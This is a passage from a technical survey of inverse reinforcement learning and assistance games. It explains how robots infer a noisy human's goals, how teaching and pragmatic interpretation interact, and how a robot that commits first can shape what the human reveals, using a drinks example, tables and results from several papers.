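Here m and n are the numbers of leader and follower actions, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and ρ is the smallest probability the follower assigns to any action he might take. The error in the recovered payoffs is ε/λ. Learning is hard when the follower is very noisy, because λ is small, and when he is nearly perfectly rational, because ρ is small. It is easiest in between, as in the drinks example. For a perfectly rational follower, earlier methods can need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

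Wu and colleagues report that past experiments with people found λ values between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The human's own payoffs in the drinks example also run from 0 to 1, and the team would earn between 1.21 and 1.03 for λ between 4 and 16. People may therefore be noisy enough to help the team, although an estimate from one kind of game may not hold in another.

In their results, the learner leads and the noisy player follows, which reverses the roles in this section. The formula for noisy choice is the same either way, but a leader can choose commitments that draw out informative responses, while a robot that follows has to learn from whatever the human does. Wu and colleagues improve their algorithm by changing the commitment when the follower keeps giving the same response. Their tests used computer-generated games with up to ten million observations, far more than any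 household robot will get. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) applies the same kind of noisy follower to games with continuous actions.

### When the robot doesn't know β

The calculations so far assume that the robot knows how noisy the human is. Ramachandran and Amir treat this parameter as fixed, while noting that the probabilities really depend on it too. A robot can instead put a prior on β and infer it together with the goal:

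P(θ, β | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(β) × P(a | θ, β)

Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the human takes the leaves. A noisier person (lower β) picks up jars more often, so the probability that β is 5 falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The robot's belief in tea rises to 0.79, between the 0.69 it would hold if it knew β was 1 and the 0.98 if it knew β was 5. If she then takes the beans while making the same drink, the two choices cancel out and the belief in tea returns to 0.5. But the robot is now 98% sure that β is 1, so it will interpret her next choice more cautiously.

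This works because the robot knows what each object is worth for each drink. If it also has to learn the sizes of the rewards, it cannot separate them from β, so the designer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the largest reward to 1. In addition, β measures only how noisy she is, so if her mistakes follow a pattern that the Boltzmann model leaves out, no value will describe them correctly.

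### When the human model is wrong

In the drinks game, a wrong value of β often does no harm. Fetching a vessel is worthwhile if the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the drink, and seeing a single jar makes it that sure for every β above about 0.87. A robot that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 1 is far too confident after seeing the leaves, but it would fetch the teapot under either value.

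The team can lose much more when the robot's model assumes the wrong kind of human mistake. Suppose someone has swapped the labels on the jars without the human knowing. She still has β = 5, but when she reaches for the tea leaves she gets the coffee beans. The robot sees the beans, becomes 98% sure that she wants coffee, and fetches the coffee press. The team earns 0.20 on average. It would earn 0.73 if the robot ignored her and always waited, and 0.99 if the robot knew about the labels.

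Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They study maximum-likelihood inference, which picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. With a uniform prior, this estimate is the peak of the Bayesian posterior. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones.

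In the worst case, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions. For any set of observations and any human model, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They construct this human by changing the probabilities of only the exact actions in the data. For example, she might be slightly more likely to push a lever to exactly 0.3174 if she had a particular goal. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a real bias that would work this way.

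They also prove a reassuring result under a further assumption, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c. Hong and colleagues explain it with a choice of flavours: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. They then show that

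expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The average covers only the true reward and the states that the human visits. As the model improves, the error bound falls in proportion. The assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task, and a small c weakens the bound.

The bound can be very loose for particular biases. If the human has false beliefs about what her actions will do, the average divergence is at most 2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ is the size of her error about the probabilities. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 800 × Δ. The bound implies that the error vanishes as the model becomes perfect, but not that it is small for a realistic model.

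The experiments are more encouraging. In grid navigation and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. These players did not account properly for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into a model of a near-optimal player, the inferred reward steadily improved. But adding a policy trained on the same players is an unusually direct way to improve a model of them, and the only unknown part of the reward was the pad's horizontal position. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data were enough to identify the reward, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

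The guarantee is useful mainly when the model's errors are small, and treating a biased person as merely noisy is a large error. Modeling a bias in the wrong form can still help. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted person ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon. A robot that modeled her as discounting the future steeply still did better than one that assumed only noise.

### Very large numbers of goals

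Sampling one reward function at a time becomes impractical when the goal is as complicated as a house. *AssistanceZero* replaces both the sampling and the simple rule for choosing actions with a neural network and a search. Its benchmark is a building game based on Minecraft, in which a human and an assistant place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the human can see the plan of the finished house. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

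Both players act at the same time in each step, so the human leads only in that the researchers fix her policy first. The assistant then looks for a best response. PPO failed to find one partly because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none.

The new method trains a single network to predict four things from the history of the game: which action the assistant should take, how much reward will follow, what the human will do next, and which block belongs in each cell. The block prediction is an approximate posterior. The simulated human's goal is known during training, so the network can learn by comparing its predictions with the actual house. It predicts each cell separately, so it chooses among ten block types in each of 1,100 cells instead of comparing 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This is enough to estimate the reward for placing a block,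 because each block contributes separately to the reward.

The assistant chooses each action by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. In each simulated step, it tries an action, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and averages the reward over the possible goals. It then predicts the goal again from the longer history. Unlike QMDP, the search can therefore account for what the assistant will learn later and what it still won't know.

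The next table compares assistants on houses they had not seen in training, using a simulated human that imitates real players. "Human actions" is the number of blocks the human placed or broke.

| | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human alone** | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| **PPO** | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| **PPO with extra training aids** | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
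| **AssistanceZero** | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Once trained, the network did equally well without the search, so its advantage over PPO came from how it had learned. A version that couldn't remember earlier steps contributed nothing, as one would expect when the evidence about the goal lies in the human's past actions.

The researchers also compared eight human models. Two came from reinforcement learning alone, and one of these approximated a Boltzmann-rational human. Three were trained to imitate five people, using recordings of 18 games. The other three combined imitation with piKL, a search method that looks for rewarding actions but stays close to what people usually do. The table shows four of the eight. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to the actions people took when they built alone.

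| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO (approximately Boltzmann-rational)** | 12.23 | 99% |
| **AlphaZero (reward-seeking search)** | 6.85 | 100% |
| **Imitation** | 1.89 | 41% |
| **piKL** | 1.98 | 75% |
| **Real people** | – | 80% |

The two reward-seeking models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Assistants trained with these models did worst when the researchers paired them with all eight simulated humans, while assistants trained with piKL did best. The Boltzmann formula can describe a slip between three objects fairly well in the drinks game, but building a house takes hundreds of connected decisions, and people follow habits and make mistakes that the reward-seeking models did not reproduce.

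Sixteen people then tested the AssistanceZero assistant trained with piKL. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times in varying order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

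## Whether the human anticipates the robot's inference

A Stackelberg leader chooses her action with the follower's response in mind. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that acting this way may not be her best response to a robot that learns from her, and they concluded that designers should expect people to behave differently. A robot that correctly assumes she is trying to be understood can learn more from the same action, but one that assumes this wrongly will mistake ordinary actions for signals.

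### From literal to teaching players

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build a ladder of players, a form of level-k reasoning in which each player responds to the one before:

1. The literal human values each action by what she could achieve alone, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule.
2. The literal robot assumes it is watching the literal human. It updates its belief by Bayesian IRL and tends to choose the action with the highest expected value.
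3. The teaching human works out what the literal robot would infer from each of her actions and how it would respond. She values an action by what the team earns after that response.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes it is watching the teaching human. It also uses Bayes' rule, but with her probabilities in place of the literal human's.

The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers why a speaker chose those particular words.

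In the drinks game, suppose the human makes almost no mistakes. The literal human takes the kettle for either drink, the literal robot waits, and the team earns 1. If the literal robot saw the human take tea leaves, it would infer tea, because a tea drinker is far more likely to pick them up by mistake than a coffee drinker. The teaching human foresees this, so she takes the matching jar, which earns her 1.8, rather than the kettle, which would earn her 1. The pragmatic robot expects the jar and responds to it as the literal robot would. Further rounds of reasoning change nothing, and the team earns 1.8.

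The best joint policy earns 1.9 by using the kettle to stand for one drink and a jar for the other. The ladder doesn't find this policy because nothing in the literal human's behaviour suggests that the kettle means tea rather than coffee. But starting from the literal human also helps the players coordinate. The two best codes are mirror images, and neither player can tell which the other will pick, whereas the ladder leads both to "leaves mean tea". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this to a Schelling focal point, a solution people settle on because it stands out.

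### The pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, did not start from a literal human. They looked for a way of teaching and a way of interpreting that already fit each other. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, but her Q-values include the effect of her action on the robot's belief b:

π_H(a | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a, aᴿ; θ))

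The robot uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule. The definition is circular, because Q depends on the robot's next belief, which depends on π_H, which in turn depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point at which all three are consistent, which Fisac and colleagues call a pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium. They calculate it by working backwards from the end of the game. They assume that the human can estimate the robot's belief. They also assume that she sees the robot's action in each step before choosing her own, because people can usually predict a robot's movement from its beginning. The robot therefore learns from her only between steps.

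In their simulated kitchen, the human and robot make soup or salad. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. At one point she waits when she could have added spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup. A literal robot given the same actions still makes salad. Malik and colleagues found a similar signal with soup and a sandwich. Only the soup needs tomatoes, so a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits for a step. Waiting would waste time if she were working alone, but here it helps the robot, because every sandwich ingredient could also go into the soup and preparing one wouldn't show which dish she wants.

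Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would make the right dish with four possible recipes.

| Human's rationality | Literal human, standard IRL | Pragmatic–pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 1** | 24% | 29% |
| **β = 2.5** | 38% | 70% |
| **β = 5** | 46% | 97% |
| **Perfect** | 71% | 100% |

A teaching human with β = 5 does much better than a perfect literal one, but at β = 1 teaching hardly helps. The comparison changes the human and the robot together, so it does not show which change produces the gain. In the later simulations by Malik and colleagues, which varied the two separately, most of the gain came from the human. The success rates in the table are for simulated humans.

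### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

A literal robot may be unable to identify the goal however rational the human is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for their turn-taking game, developing an argument from Lazarski's *One Step to Alignment* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton. Let θ* be the human's true goal and θ′ the only alternative. Suppose that a human working alone would have k equally good actions for θ* and m for θ′, and that all k are also among the m. When she takes one of the k actions, the literal robot's belief in θ* approaches

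m × b(θ*) / (m × b(θ*) + k × b(θ′))

as the rationality it assumes increases, where b is its belief beforehand. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a nearly perfect literal human takes each of her best actions equally often, with probability 1/k for one goal and 1/m for the other. The result is always below 1 if the robot gave θ′ any chance to begin with. If k = m, as with the kettle, the robot learns nothing.

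Their example is a block-building game with two possible target shapes of four blocks each. The human places the first block, which reveals nothing about the target because both shapes need it, and the robot places a second on top. Each player then places one more block. The wide shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect block loses 1.

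If the human wants the wide shape, her only good move is to the side. If she wants the tall one, either move is good. So k = 1 and m = 2, and after seeing her place a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises from b to at most

2b / (1 + b)

This stays below one half if b is less than 1/3. Suppose the human wants the wide shape and the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that she does. If she places her block at the side, the robot's belief rises to only 0.33, so it places its own block on top. If she places hers on top, the robot is sure she wants the tall shape and places its block at the side. Either way, they build the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot "short-term incorrigible", meaning that nothing the human does in that step can correct it.

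### How teaching overcomes the limit

A teaching human has a reason to prefer one of the two moves even when she wants the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume she expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes, modeled by its own rationality parameter βᴿ. The table shows the reward she expects from each move if the robot's starting belief in the wide shape is 0.2 and βᴿ = 1.

| | She places a block at the side | She places a block on top |
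|---|---|---|
| **She wants the wide shape** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **She wants the tall shape** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She should place her block on top if she wants the tall shape, because this makes her goal clear to the robot and a mistake less likely, and at the side if she wants the wide shape. Each move now indicates only one goal, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can be almost certain she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

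This certainty requires a nearly perfect human. The next table applies their formulas to the same case for different values of the human's rationality parameter βᴴ. It shows each robot's belief in the wide shape after that robot sees a block at the side.

| βᴴ | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 1.00 |

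Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's own experiments are calculations of this kind, with no human participants. Their plots show the same pattern for a range of starting beliefs. From a starting belief of 0.01, the literal robot's belief can reach only about 0.02, while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1.

The result also depends on how often the human expects the robot to make mistakes. If the literal robot never made any, both moves would earn 2 when she wants the tall shape and 0 when she wants the wide one, so she would have no reason to prefer either. With βᴿ = 1 and a starting belief of 0.2, the pragmatic robot's belief passes one half when βᴴ exceeds about 2.7. With βᴿ = 10, βᴴ must exceed about 545, because the two moves then differ in value by only about 0.003. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for starting beliefs below 1/3, the required βᴴ grows exponentially with βᴿ. βᴿ describes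 what the human thinks of the robot, although they treat it as a setting for the designer to choose. Someone who trusts the robot to respond well might have little reason to signal clearly.

### When one round is enough

The pragmatic robot and teaching human do not always form the best possible pair, as the drinks game shows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that they do in a class of games they call action-separable, which meet two conditions in the limit where both players are perfectly rational:

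- For every goal, the teaching human's best actions are different from her best actions for any other goal.
- Signalling costs nothing, so each of these actions can still lead to the highest reward the team could earn if the robot knew the goal.

The theorem then requires only one round of best responses after the literal robot. The human's action identifies the goal, and the robot responds as if it had known the goal all along. The team therefore earns as much as it would with full information, which is the most any pair of policies can earn. Because the players share a reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone.

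This also removes a problem with QMDP, a shortcut that assumes the robot will know the goal after one step. That assumption is usually too optimistic, but it is true in an action-separable game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a two-player version of QMDP to estimate future rewards.

Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks the two conditions and finds the solution:

1. For each human action, calculate what the literal robot would believe and how it would respond, allowing for some mistakes.
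2. Use these responses to calculate the value of each action to the teaching human.
3. List her best actions for each goal.
4. Stop and report failure if an action appears under two goals or cannot lead to the full-information reward.
5. Otherwise, return the list. The robot uses it in reverse, looking up her action to find her goal.

The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. This is about the same as the time needed to solve the game when the robot knows the goal.

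The drinks game fails the second condition, because taking the leaves limits the team to 1.8 when it could earn 2 with full information. It would pass if the leaves were worth 1 for tea and the beans 1 for coffee. The human would then lose nothing by taking the jar instead of the kettle, and the team would earn 2.

The first condition is also restrictive because each goal needs at least one action of its own, so there must be at least as many human actions as goals. A human choosing among three objects cannot signal which of ten drinks they want in one step, and AssistanceZero's building game is far from meeting the condition. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which one action fits several goals to future work. Their block-building analysis also leaves out more serious errors, such as placing a block far from the others, because a Boltzmann-rational human would rarely make them.

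### When the robot misjudges the human

In the drinks game, a robot that mistakenly expects the human to teach can lose as much as one that fails to recognize teaching. The table shows the team's average payoff for four humans and two robots. One robot is literal, and the other expects a code in which the kettle means tea and the beans mean coffee.

| | Literal robot | Robot expecting the code |
|---|---|---|
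| **Literal human, always takes the kettle** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Literal human, β = 5** | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| **Human using the code** | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| **Human teaching with leaves and beans** | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When the literal human always takes the kettle, a robot that expects the code always fetches the teapot. The team then earns 2 if she wants tea and −1 if she wants coffee. When a human uses the code with a literal robot, the robot waits when it sees the kettle, and the team earns 1 for tea and 1.8 for coffee.

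Teaching with leaves and beans is again the safe choice, since it earns the same with either robot. If the other possibility is a literal robot, using the code is worthwhile only when the robot is more than 80% likely to expect it.

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such mismatches in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, let H₁ be the teaching human, and let R₁ be the robot that best-responds to her. In any game with a shared payoff U,

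U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The left inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the right one holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds because Milli and Dragan assume that H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as H₀ does. H₁ need not be optimal, so the result covers many kinds of imperfect human. With the code as H₁, the four payoffs in the drinks game are 1.9, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.5.

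Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice. This is right about the worst case, since the literal robot earns at least 1.0 with either human, while the robot that expects the code may earn only 0.5. But the worst case does not show which robot does better on average. Here, a robot that assumes the wrong human earns 0.5 less than one that assumes the right human, whichever human it faces. A designer should therefore choose the robot that expects the code if more than half of the robot's users will use the code.

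### Evidence from people

People change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which some participants did a task and others showed a partner how to do it. In the first, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who were showing more often took a path that ruled out the other goals early, on 1.82 of every 3 relevant trials compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task. They also made sharp turns more often on the way to one goal, although the researchers' model predicted no difference for that goal.

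The second experiment, with 58 people, used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that someone else would watch their path and apply what it taught them to a different grid, and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's points. The showing group visited a wider variety of safe colours and sometimes looped back over them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points on their own grids. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes a literal human, also learned the rewards better from the showing group.

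Milli and Dragan used the data from this second experiment to compare a literal robot with a pragmatic one. Their simulated teaching human received the task reward plus a bonus, proportional to a parameter κ, whenever the literal robot's belief in the true reward function increased. The pragmatic robot assumed people behaved this way. Both robots watched each path and guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions.

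As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one with people who were teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot did better, so the problem was that real teachers did not behave like the model.

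Some people in the showing group may not have been teaching. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also modeled people who mix the two styles from one action to the next. The pragmatic robot's accuracy was 97% when everyone had the same mixture, but 90% when the mixture was fitted to each person. Even at 90%, it would still have beaten the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

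Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can become better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. They construct an example with two goals and nine observations. One model makes the observed actions four times as likely as another does, but gives the correct set of goals a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other model. (The formula printed in the paper would make the second figure 0.099, but the paper's data give 0.148.) The example depends on a mistaken prior, since the robot assigns the two goals equal probability although one is twice as common in the data. The same thing can happen with a correct prior if a model improves only at predicting habits unrelated to the goal.

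The participants thought they were teaching another person, and they did not help a robot in real time. The experiment measured whether the robot guessed the whole reward function correctly, not how much the team earned. Still, a pragmatic robot needs a detailed model of how people teach, and the best available model was not accurate enough. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of assuming more about the teacher.

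### Control over the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. This gives her more control over the outcome and makes the robot less likely to act on an overconfident guess. They did not test this on Milli and Dragan's data, but it could be checked in their block-building game.

Suppose the human is literal and perfectly rational, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that she wants the wide shape. If she does want the wide shape, she places her block at the side. The pragmatic robot does the same and they earn 2, while with the literal robot, which would have built the tall shape, they would have earned 0. If she wants the tall shape, she places her block at the side half the time. When she does, the pragmatic robot misunderstands her and they earn 0, so their average for this goal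 is 1. With the literal robot, they would always have earned 2 for this goal.

If a human who isn't teaching wants the wide shape 20% of the time, the pragmatic robot averages 1.2 and the literal robot 1.6. With a teaching human, the pragmatic robot averages 2 and the literal robot still averages 1.6. The pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of the people it works with are teaching. If people want the wide shape only 1% of the time, and the robot knows this, more than 98% of them would have to be teaching for the pragmatic robot to be better.

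The reply is more convincing when the robot's starting belief is wrong. If the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 but people want it half the time, the pragmatic robot averages 1.5 with literal humans, even though it is wrong about how they choose their actions, while the literal robot averages 1.

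## The reverse order: the robot commits first and the human responds

If the human ignores the robot and always takes the kettle, a robot that follows never learns which drink she wants. Leading lets the robot change her options. Suppose it locks the kettle away for one round, tells her so and does nothing else. She then takes the tea leaves if she wants tea and the coffee beans if she wants coffee, without meaning to teach the robot anything. The team earns 0.8 in that round instead of 1, but the robot now knows the drink, so the team earns 2 in the next round. The total of 2.8 matches what the team could earn if she deliberately signalled with the two jars.

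The lock also works when the human makes mistakes. At β = 5, it lowers the average value of her own choice from 0.94 to 0.79 but raises the information her choice gives about the drink from 0.24 to 0.87 bits.

### Why researchers make the robot the leader

A Stackelberg leader needs to make a visible, binding commitment. People rarely do this, but an engineer can publish a robot's policy and build the robot to follow it.

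Announcing a policy can also settle which code the players use. Suppose the human still acts first in each round, but the robot has announced that it will treat the kettle as a request for tea. She then takes the kettle when she wants tea and the beans when she wants coffee, and the team averages 1.9 with no risk that she uses the mirror-image code. If she knows the policy but chooses noisily, with β = 5, the average is still 1.87.

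The human's problem also becomes simpler, because once the robot has committed, she faces an ordinary MDP in which the robot is part of the environment. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) accept that she may not be a planner, but defend the model as a description of how she behaves after adapting to the robot. This is plausible if the robot behaves the same way every day, but less plausible if it changes its policy as it learns, because she then has to understand each new policy before she has had time to get used to it.

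### The robot as designer of the human's environment

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, combine a leading robot, a hidden goal and a human who may be suboptimal. The human and robot share a reward r(s) that depends only on the state of the world. Both know how their actions change the state, but only the human knows r. They play a series of episodes:

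1. The robot commits to a policy π_R, which gives its action, or a probability for each action, in every state.
2. The human sees this policy and responds with a policy of her own.
3. Both follow their policies, acting simultaneously in each step, until the episode ends.
4. The robot observes either her whole policy or only the states and actions that occurred. It never sees the rewards.
5. The robot revises its estimate of r and chooses a policy for the next episode.

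From the human's side, committing to π_R fixes the probability of each next state:

T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_R(aᴿ | s) × T(s′ | s, a, aᴿ)

where the sum runs over the robot's actions aᴿ. Each robot policy therefore gives her a different environment with the same states, actions and rewards. If the robot's job is to unlock doors in a maze, choosing a policy amounts to choosing the layout. In ordinary IRL, by contrast, the observer watches someone act in a single environment that it had no part in choosing.

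The benefit depends on how much each player's actions affect what happens next. If the robot's actions have no effect, every robot policy creates the same environment and the problem reduces to ordinary IRL. If the human's actions have no effect, the robot can't learn what she wants by observing them.

### What one response rules out

Suppose the human responds perfectly and the robot sees her whole policy. A reward function is feasible if her response would be optimal under it. Adapting a result that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved for ordinary IRL, Kleine Büning and colleagues show that r is feasible exactly when, in every state and for every human action b,

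(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

P is the table of next-state probabilities when both players follow their policies. P_b is the same table when she takes action b instead, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹ r lists the value of each state under the two policies. The condition therefore requires the action her policy chooses to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those b would reach.

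Each of these inequalities is linear in r, so the robot can collect them over many episodes and use standard software to search for a reward function that satisfies them all. The inequalities can never identify r completely, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, leaves her best response unchanged. These changes don't affect the best joint policy either, so the robot doesn't need to know the scale or shift. A reward function that gives every state the same reward also fits any behaviour, so the robot has to exclude it by assumption.

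### One environment can identify the reward

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for some robot policy, a single response from the human is enough to identify her reward function up to scale and shift. The result assumes that she responds optimally and that the robot can create any transition probabilities for her.

Here is a small example built by the method in their proof. Suppose rooms A, B and C are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to the human. Each room has two doors. One always leads to a room picked at random from the three, and the robot chooses where the other leads. The table shows its choices.

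| She is in | The other door leads to | What she reveals by taking the random door |
|---|---|---|
| **Room A** | B for certain | B is worth no more than the average of A and C |
| **Room B** | A or C, with equal probability | B is worth no less than the average of A and C |
| **Room C** | A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 | C is worth no less than A |

If she takes the random door in every room, B's value must be exactly halfway between those of A and C, and C can't be worth less than A. Only the scale and shift of the values remain unknown.

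The theorem's main assumption is that the robot can make a door lead to any room with any probability, which few robots could do. The robot would also have to know the rewards already to design the right doors. If B were worth 0.6, for example, the doors would need to lead somewhere else. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore use the result to show that the robot can test a guess by building the environment that would confirm a particular reward function and checking whether the human's response leaves any others feasible.

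Even this test depends on how she breaks ties. In rooms A and B, both doors are worth 0.5 on average, so she has no reason to prefer the random one. If she took the other door in room A, the robot could no longer tell that B was exactly halfway. The general proof has the same weakness, because it leaves her indifferent between her actions in every state but one. A noisy human would take either door about equally often in rooms A and B, so one walk through the rooms would not show the pattern the proof needs.

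### Learning from a human who responds perfectly

Kleine Büning and colleagues also give an algorithm that works with whatever environments the robot can create. It considers only reward functions whose values are non-negative and add up to 1, which loses nothing because scale and shift don't matter. In each episode, the robot:

1. commits to a policy and observes the human's whole response
2. adds the new inequalities to those from earlier episodes
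3. draws a random weight for each state and uses linear programming to find the feasible reward function with the highest weighted total, trying again if the result is the same in every state
4. works out the best joint policy for that reward function and commits to its own half in the next episode.

If the human responds optimally, the robot does best by committing to its part of the best joint policy, for the reason given earlier for a human leader.

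The algorithm's average regret falls to zero under two conditions. First, the human must break ties between best responses at random. Second, whenever the robot's guess about r leads it to a suboptimal policy, she must have a best response that would be a mistake if the guess were right, so that her response can expose the error. The proof divides the possible reward functions into finitely many groups, according to which responses they make optimal. Each time the robot plays a suboptimal policy, there is some probability that her response eliminates a whole group, so eventually the only guesses left are ones that lead to optimal policies. The result gives no bound on how long this takes.

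The drinks game shows what happens when the second condition fails. Suppose the robot must commit to fetching a vessel or waiting before it sees what the human picks up. Her best response is then to pick up the kettle whichever drink she wants, so the robot never learns that it guessed wrong. If it guesses tea and coffee equally often, the team averages 0.5 per round indefinitely, whereas waiting would earn 1 per round.

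The robot never waits because the algorithm plans for one reward function at a time, as if that function were certain to be correct. It would never lock the kettle away either, because that isn't the best move for either drink. The robot learns only when an action chosen to help happens to prompt an informative response from the human.

### The posterior over rewards and β

A noisy human may take an action that is not optimal under any sensible reward function, so the inequalities no longer work. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore switch to Bayesian IRL for this case and assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational in the environment that the robot has created:

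π_H(a | s, π_R; r, β) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; π_R, r))

Here Q is the value of action a if she acts perfectly afterwards, given the robot's policy. The robot knows neither r nor β. After several episodes, its posterior is

P(r, β | observations) ∝ P(r) × P(β) × Π π_H(a | s, π_R; r, β)

The product covers every action she took in every episode, and each factor uses the policy the robot committed to in that episode. (The paper also prints a shorter form that wrongly leaves out the Boltzmann denominators.) The robot needs only the states and actions it saw, not her whole policy.

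Suppose β is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the robot always waits. In the first episode, the human takes the kettle. In the second, the robot has locked the kettle away, and she takes the tea leaves. The posterior probability of tea is then 0.87, and the probability that β is 5 is 0.61. If the robot didn't account for the lock, it would put the probability that β is 5 at only 0.44, because it would attribute her not taking the kettle to carelessness rather than to its own policy.

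As before, the data cannot separate the scale of the rewards from β. This does not matter here, because the scale does not affect which robot policy is best.

To approximate the posterior, Kleine Büning and colleagues use a random walk, similar to PolicyWalk, through pairs of reward functions and β values. The prior is uniform over rewards and exponential over β. After each episode, the robot averages the reward functions and β values the walk has visited, and commits to a policy that is approximately optimal for those averages.

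### No commitment need be best from every state

Choosing that policy is difficult because, as Kleine Büning and colleagues prove, a leader with a Boltzmann-rational follower may have no policy that is best from every state. An ordinary MDP always has such a policy, and planners rely on this when they work backwards, using their decisions for later states to plan earlier ones.

Suppose the human can finish a task worth 3 or go to a cupboard. If she goes to the cupboard, the robot can open it, which is worth 1, or keep it shut, which is worth nothing. Once she is there, the robot should open it. But the robot commits before she chooses, and with β = 1 she goes to the cupboard 12% of the time if the robot commits to opening it, compared with 5% if it commits to keeping it shut. The team averages 2.76 in the first case and 2.86 in the second. The robot's best policy from the start is therefore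 to keep the cupboard shut, even though opening it is better once she is there. This conflict would disappear with a perfectly rational human, who would always finish the task.

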